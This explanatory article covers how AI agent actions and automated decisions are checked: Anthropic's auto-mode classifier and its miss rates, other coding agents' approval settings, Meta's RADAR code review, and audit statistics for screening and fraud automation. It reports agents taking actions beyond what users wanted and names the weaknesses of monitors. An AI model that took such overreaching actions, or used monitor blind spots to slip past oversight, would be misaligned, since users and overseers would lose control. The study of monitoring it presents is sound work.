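Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second looks again, with more reasoning, at whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions needlessly blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
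|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless stops but lets through more than twice as many unwanted actions as the first stage alone. Because the test had only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

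OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of unwanted actions in a test by Trębacz and colleagues, but the actions were synthetic, so the two miss rates aren't comparable. The reviewer also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin a day's work.

Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. The first group is large, since by August a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

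Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and the comparison left out unflagged sessions.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, unless users had already chosen another setting. Other products differ in what happens to an action that fails the check:

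- **Claude Code** usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.
- **Codex** also looks for another route first. But according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, permission to control an app on the user's computer still comes from the user.
- **Visual Studio Code**, Microsoft's code editor, asks for manual approval by default. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an "assisted" setting in which a language model judges each action and sends the user any it does not approve.
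- **GitHub Copilot** has an Autopilot setting, which GitHub (2026) introduced as a preview, in which agents approve their own actions. Companies can stop employees from skipping prompts, as GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains.

### Code that no person reviews

Software companies traditionally have a second programmer read each change before it goes into use. Agents now produce code faster than people can read it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

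*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that sends only some code changes to a person. To be approved automatically, a change must pass fixed rules, a model that predicts how likely it is to cause an incident, a review by a language model, and automated tests. Changes from trusted automated sources meet the risk limit if they are in the safest 50%, while changes written by people must by default be in the safest 5%. Some human-written changes go into use immediately, and a person reviews them afterwards. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

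RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and programmers later reversed them at a third of the rate.

Those comparisons are weak evidence about whether skipping human review is safe, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. As an example of the risk model's accuracy, Adams and colleagues say it can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, the other 90% would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes, regardless of how they were reviewed.

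Meta also relaxed one of the risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that this did not make the system less safe, but they give only overall rates. To show that the increase was justified, they would need to compare the incident rate for the newly included changes alone with the rate for similar changes that people reviewed.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code among programmers. Adams and colleagues think the loss of this benefit is acceptable so far, but warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more work.

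An AI reviewer can advise people instead of replacing them, but they may ignore it if it gives too many warnings. OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every change to its internal code, and accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more problems in return for fewer false alarms.

### Whether fewer prompts improve attention

If frequent prompts make people approve by habit, fewer and better-chosen ones might make them pay attention. But people may also be just as careless with the prompts that remain, in which case cutting the number only means that people see fewer of the agent's actions.

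The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the first view. So does the finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of permission requests, although they may reject plans because they dislike them, not because the plans are dangerous.

The most direct test had less encouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant to approve or deny, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set standing rules in advance for four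 categories of action, such as spending money.

| | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 60% |
| Asked about actions a model chose | 10 | 54% |
| Followed the person's own rules | 10.9 on average | 40% |

The model raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but people refused slightly fewer of them, a drop that could be chance. Letting participants write their own rules didn't help because they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. The whole study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show whether fewer prompts prevent the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

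A simple condition shows what better attention would have to achieve. If s is the share of harmful actions that the filter sends to a person, fewer prompts are safer when

s × (share refused with few prompts) > share refused with prompts for everything

In Anthropic's test, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the classifier had sent them only the 89% it caught, and they had refused 17% of those, as they did early in a session, they would have stopped about 15% of all dangerous commands, barely more than when they were prompted for everything. Auto mode stops far more because the classifier blocks actions itself, so its success is not evidence that people pay more attention when prompts are rare. For someone careful enough to catch 95% of dangerous commands, a filter that passes on only 89% would make things worse, because they would miss the other 11% even if they refused every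 dangerous command they saw.

People might respond better to a rare prompt that explains the danger than to an ordinary one early in a session. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers to three versions of the same agent for several months of normal work. One would ask about every action, another would ask only about actions a classifier flagged, and the third would let the classifier block actions without asking. Each group would receive the same planted commands, with safeguards to prevent damage. The researchers would need to count every dangerous command that got through, including those the developer never saw, and check a random sample of the real actions that ran without a prompt. If the second group refused far more of the commands they saw than the first group did, and fewer got through overall, better-chosen prompts would be worth having. If their refusal rate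 hardly changed, the filter would only have reduced the number of actions they reviewed.

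## How closed cases can be checked and limits set

To measure silent errors directly, an organisation has to have people reopen some closed cases. A random audit reopens a known fraction of them. In the invented example, the organisation might pick 160 of the 8,000 closed cases (2%) at random each week and add them to the reviewers' queue.

Reviewers should not know which cases the model has already decided, because they might take less care over a case that looks settled. The software must hide the model's answer and display audited and deferred cases alike. If deferred cases carry a message saying that the model has deferred, reviewers can identify the audited cases by its absence, so the organisation needs separate auditors.

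If every closed case has the same chance of selection, the share of audited cases that are wrong is an estimate of selective risk. An organisation can also audit some cases more heavily, as long as it gives each error a weight of 1 divided by the case's chance of selection:

estimated selective risk = (sum of the weights of the errors found) / (number of closed cases)

Suppose it audits 10% of the 1,000 closed cases nearest the threshold and 1% of the other 7,000, or 170 cases in all. If it finds four errors in the first group and one in the second, it estimates 4 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 140 silent errors, a selective risk of 1.75%. Without the one error in the second group, the estimate would be 0.5%. Auditing mainly near the threshold finds more errors but provides little information about the confident mistakes that are hardest to notice in any other way.

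### How many cases to audit

Small audits often find no errors even when some exist. If 1% of closed cases are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no wrong ones.

An audit that finds no errors in n cases puts an upper limit on the error rate. The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which an audit of n cases would find no errors only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

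| Cases audited | Chance of finding no error if 1% are wrong | 95% upper bound if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 160 | 20% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.3% |

Detecting a change takes many more cases. When the manager in the invented example raised coverage from 80% to 90%, selective risk rose from 1% to 2.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the number of audited cases needed in each period is

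(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.026 × 0.974) / (0.026 − 0.01)²

or roughly 1,100. At 160 a week, it would take seven weeks to audit that many, and the model would make about 1,050 extra silent errors in that time.

Audits also take up reviewers' time, which the system is supposed to save. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated this trade-off on past online payments. The system approved payments automatically only where audits supported a fraud rate below 2%, and audit results arrived three days late. When it audited 5% of payments, people reviewed 27.0% of them in total, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

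### Rare and severe errors

Random audits work worst for rare, severe errors. In the Spanish breast screening trial, the AI strategy missed 11 cancers among 19,917 examinations that nobody would have read. Even with perfect auditors, a random audit of 1,000 of these examinations would have had a 57% chance of finding none of the 11. To show that a severe error affects fewer than one case in 10,000, an organisation would need to audit about 30,000 cases without finding one.

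The number of errors can also understate their cost. In one set of card payments that Deng tested, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

One remedy is to audit the cases where a mistake would do most harm. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) considers the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Its method gives priority to cases where the outcome is most uncertain and a bad one would add most to that loss, relative to the cost of checking. Mansouri tested it on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes narrowed the range of possible losses by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random.

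This is a large gain, but the method has to assume a limit on how much unchecked cases differ from similar checked ones. A new type of fraud could break that assumption, so it makes sense to keep part of the audit random.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses audits to adjust the confidence threshold automatically, with the aim of limiting the share of the model's errors that no person catches. People review every case below the threshold and spot-check a random few above it. If the target share is 20%, the spot-check rate is 2% and the step size, which sets how fast the threshold moves, is 0.001, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.039, while an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.0002.

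The method needs no assumptions about the data, but its guarantee depends on how many errors the model makes. On average, the share that escapes is within

(1/step size + 1/spot-check rate) / (number of model errors)

of the target. In the invented example, the model would get 580 cases a week wrong if it decided them all, or about 30,000 a year. The guarantee after a year is then within 3.5 percentage points of the target. With a tenth as many errors, it would be within 35 points, which is useless. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits uncaught errors as a share of all cases. That guarantee is much tighter, but a system could meet it while missing most of the few errors that occur.

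### When the auditor is wrong

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right. In the invented example, people are right on 98% of easy cases. If these are yes-or-no cases and mistakes are independent, an auditor will disagree with the model on about 3% of closed cases, although the model is wrong on only 1%. Two-thirds of those disagreements would be the auditor's mistakes. Because of these mistakes, detecting the rise to 2.6% would take about 2,400 cases in each period instead of about 1,100.

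Asking a second expert to settle each disagreement largely solves this, and with 160 audited cases it would add about five reviews a week. The second expert won't catch mistakes that the auditor shares with the model, because those produce no disagreement. If auditors overlook half of the model's errors, a selective risk of 1% will be measured as 0.5%. Shared mistakes could be common, since the wildlife volunteers did no better than chance on the deferred photographs that the model got wrong.

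The organisation that made the decisions should not control which cases the auditors receive. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of 613 cervical screening slides that laboratories had reported as normal but that might have been missed cancers. The researchers mixed these with 1,226 randomly chosen slides so that the experts could not tell which were suspect. But laboratories refused or were unable to provide some slides, and after further exclusions only 61% of the suspect slides remained.

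*Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports that a double-blind review reclassified 27.1% of negative smears as false negatives, and that published figures range from 15% to 65%. Some of that variation comes from differences between patients, but there is still reason to be cautious about an error rate from a single audit team.

### Ordinary cases and inserted test cases

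A blind audit also gives reviewers some ordinary cases, which could help them remember what a normal case looks like. In the invented example, the 160 audit cases would make up about 7% of the reviewers' queue and, at a minute each, add 160 minutes to 9,000 minutes of weekly work.

No experiment has tested whether mixing in easy cases keeps reviewers of deferred cases accurate. The galaxy study varied the balance between classes, not the difficulty of the cases. If nearly all the easy cases are negative, adding them could make reviewers miss more of the positive ones. For example, if 300 of the 2,000 deferred cases are positive, adding 2,000 negative cases would cut the share of positives from 15% to 7.5%.

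Airports do the reverse and insert positive cases. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives onto images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of these projected threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

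Screeners at the airport studied found 88% of the inserted threats. This may overstate how well they find real ones, because some inserted images look fake. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on the prevalence effect, which gives good support to the reasoning behind inserted threats. Evidence that inserted threats help screeners find real ones is more indirect. Riz à Porta and colleagues infer a possible benefit from research on feedback and motivation, but their own study measured realism, not detection of real threats.

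Inserted cases can show within days that a reviewer misses one positive case in eight, which might take thousands of ordinary cases to establish. Unlike a random audit, however, they don't measure how many closed cases the model got wrong. An organisation could feed test cases to the model too, but this would reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought to test for.

### Cervical slides and a 25% cap

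Cervical screening has used a fixed limit on coverage since the 1990s. In May 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap, a machine that scans slides for abnormal cells, as a first screen. The approval, reproduced in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, describes three limits:

- The machine could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review.
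- It had to select at least 15% for a second manual review.
- Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated high-risk.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial, tested a successor, BD FocalPoint, on samples from Greater Manchester. The machine marked 21.9% of slides as needing no further review. People read every slide anyway, so the researchers could count the disease that the machine would have missed. CIN2+ means moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer, and CIN3+ excludes the moderate changes.

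| | All slides | Routine screening slides only |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "no further review" | 4,569 | 3,740 |
| CIN2+ among them | 10 | 2 |
| Share of all CIN2+ found | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| CIN3+ among them | 4 | 1 |

Eight of the 10 missed cases came from outside routine screening, which supports keeping high-risk groups out of the closed cases. The counts are minimums because the manual readers could also have missed disease.

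The quality check did much worse than the machine. A person quickly reviewed 4,910 slides marked "no further review" and flagged 26 as possibly abnormal. Doctors later found nothing more serious than CIN1, a mild change, in those 26 women. The check missed all four CIN3+ cases, so a laboratory that relied on it would have concluded that the machine had missed nothing serious.

Kitchener and colleagues still found the "no further review" option very reliable and calculated that it would save money. Having people read these slides would be better value only if the health service were willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ detected. Automation-assisted reading of the other slides was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, and they recommended against it. In July 2011, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* reported that the NHS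 screening programme had approved "no further review".

### Laboratory results released automatically

Medical laboratories release many test results without a person checking them, a practice called autoverification. Typical rules hold a result back if it is outside set limits, differs too much from the patient's previous result or has a warning from the analyser. These rules limit which results go out unchecked but don't cap the share that do.

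*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system with 25,487 rules that automatically generates about 80,000 reports a day. According to the paper, the College of American Pathologists and the international standard ISO 15189 both require laboratories to verify that such a system works before using it.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports one such check. In a trial run, 4,540 of 5,913 specimens (76.8%) passed the rules. Two senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 of the passed specimens (one in 30) and found no misses. The laboratory then put the system into routine use, and 43,224 of 57,488 specimens passed in three months.

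Random sampling was the right method, but 151 cases are too few to establish a low error rate. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2%, or about 860 wrongly released results in those three months, though the true number may well be close to zero.

Laboratories also feel pressure to raise coverage. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* treats the pass rate as a measure of efficiency and reports that new rules raised it by 19% to 51% across 20 laboratories. A higher pass rate saves work but does not show that the extra results were safe to release.

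### Other checks and limits

#### A second model

A second model can check the first model's closed cases and send suspicious ones to a person. The safety net in breast screening instead uses a model to check a person's decision. If a second model in the invented example flagged 60% of the silent errors and 2% of the correct decisions, it would send people 48 errors and about 158 correct decisions a week. Reviewing them would cost about £2,060 and could prevent up to £9,600 of harm.

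The other 32 errors, which both models get wrong, would remain. Similar models may share many mistakes, so agreement between them can't replace a human audit. Gibbs and colleagues combined model and human checks by having GPT-5.4 judge whether other models' responses were safe, backed by human verdicts. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review stayed close to the target on one benchmark. On another, which includes prompts designed to fool automated judges, the share slightly exceeded the target with two of the three methods.

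#### Alerts for changed inputs

Software can compare new cases with old ones and raise an alert if the inputs or confidence scores change. This is easy to do because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, although somebody has to investigate the false alarms. It can't detect a change in the right answers when the inputs look the same, for example when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases.

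Deng proves the stronger point that, without some assumption about how error rates change, the same records could occur whether every current automated decision is right or every one is wrong. An alert is therefore a good reason to start an audit, but the lack of an alert is not evidence that the system is safe.

#### A fixed maximum coverage

A cap on coverage is easy to enforce and stops coverage from creeping above a set level, but it also blocks increases that a better model would justify. With the improved model in the invented example, an 80% cap would cost £12,000 a week in unnecessary reviews and extra errors.

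A cap limits how many cases the system closes, but the error rate among those cases can still rise while coverage stays the same. The cap also needs to specify what it counts. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, a laboratory automatically released 71.1% of tests but only 21% of tubes, since a tube usually needs several tests. The laboratory would have exceeded a 50% cap if it applied to tests, but not if it applied to tubes.

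#### No increase without an audit

An organisation can instead let coverage rise only when an audit supports it. In the invented example, the limit for the middling cases was a 10% error rate. The organisation could test the model on 200 of these cases while people still decide them, and let the model take over if it makes no more than 12 errors. A model with a 4% error rate would pass more than nine times in ten, and one with a 15% error rate would almost never pass. This takes far fewer cases than detecting a rise in average selective risk, because it tests only the cases that would move from people to the model.

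The £2,000 for 200 reviews is small compared with the possible savings, although the judges must be more reliable than ordinary reviewers. Managers could still get around the rule by repeating the test until the model passes. A bad model with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Deng's method avoids this by dividing the permitted chance of a mistake among all the dates and thresholds it tests.

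Approval also goes out of date. When Deng allowed for a possible rise in the fraud rate of 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of online payments the system could decide fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. But in a stress test, assuming half the true rate of change led the method to approve unsafe automation up to 61% of the time.

The rule works in both directions only if cases return to people when the evidence expires and the organisation has enough reviewers to take them. In Deng's simulation of card payments, people reviewed an average of 46% of cases, but in at least one hour in 20 they had to review all of them.
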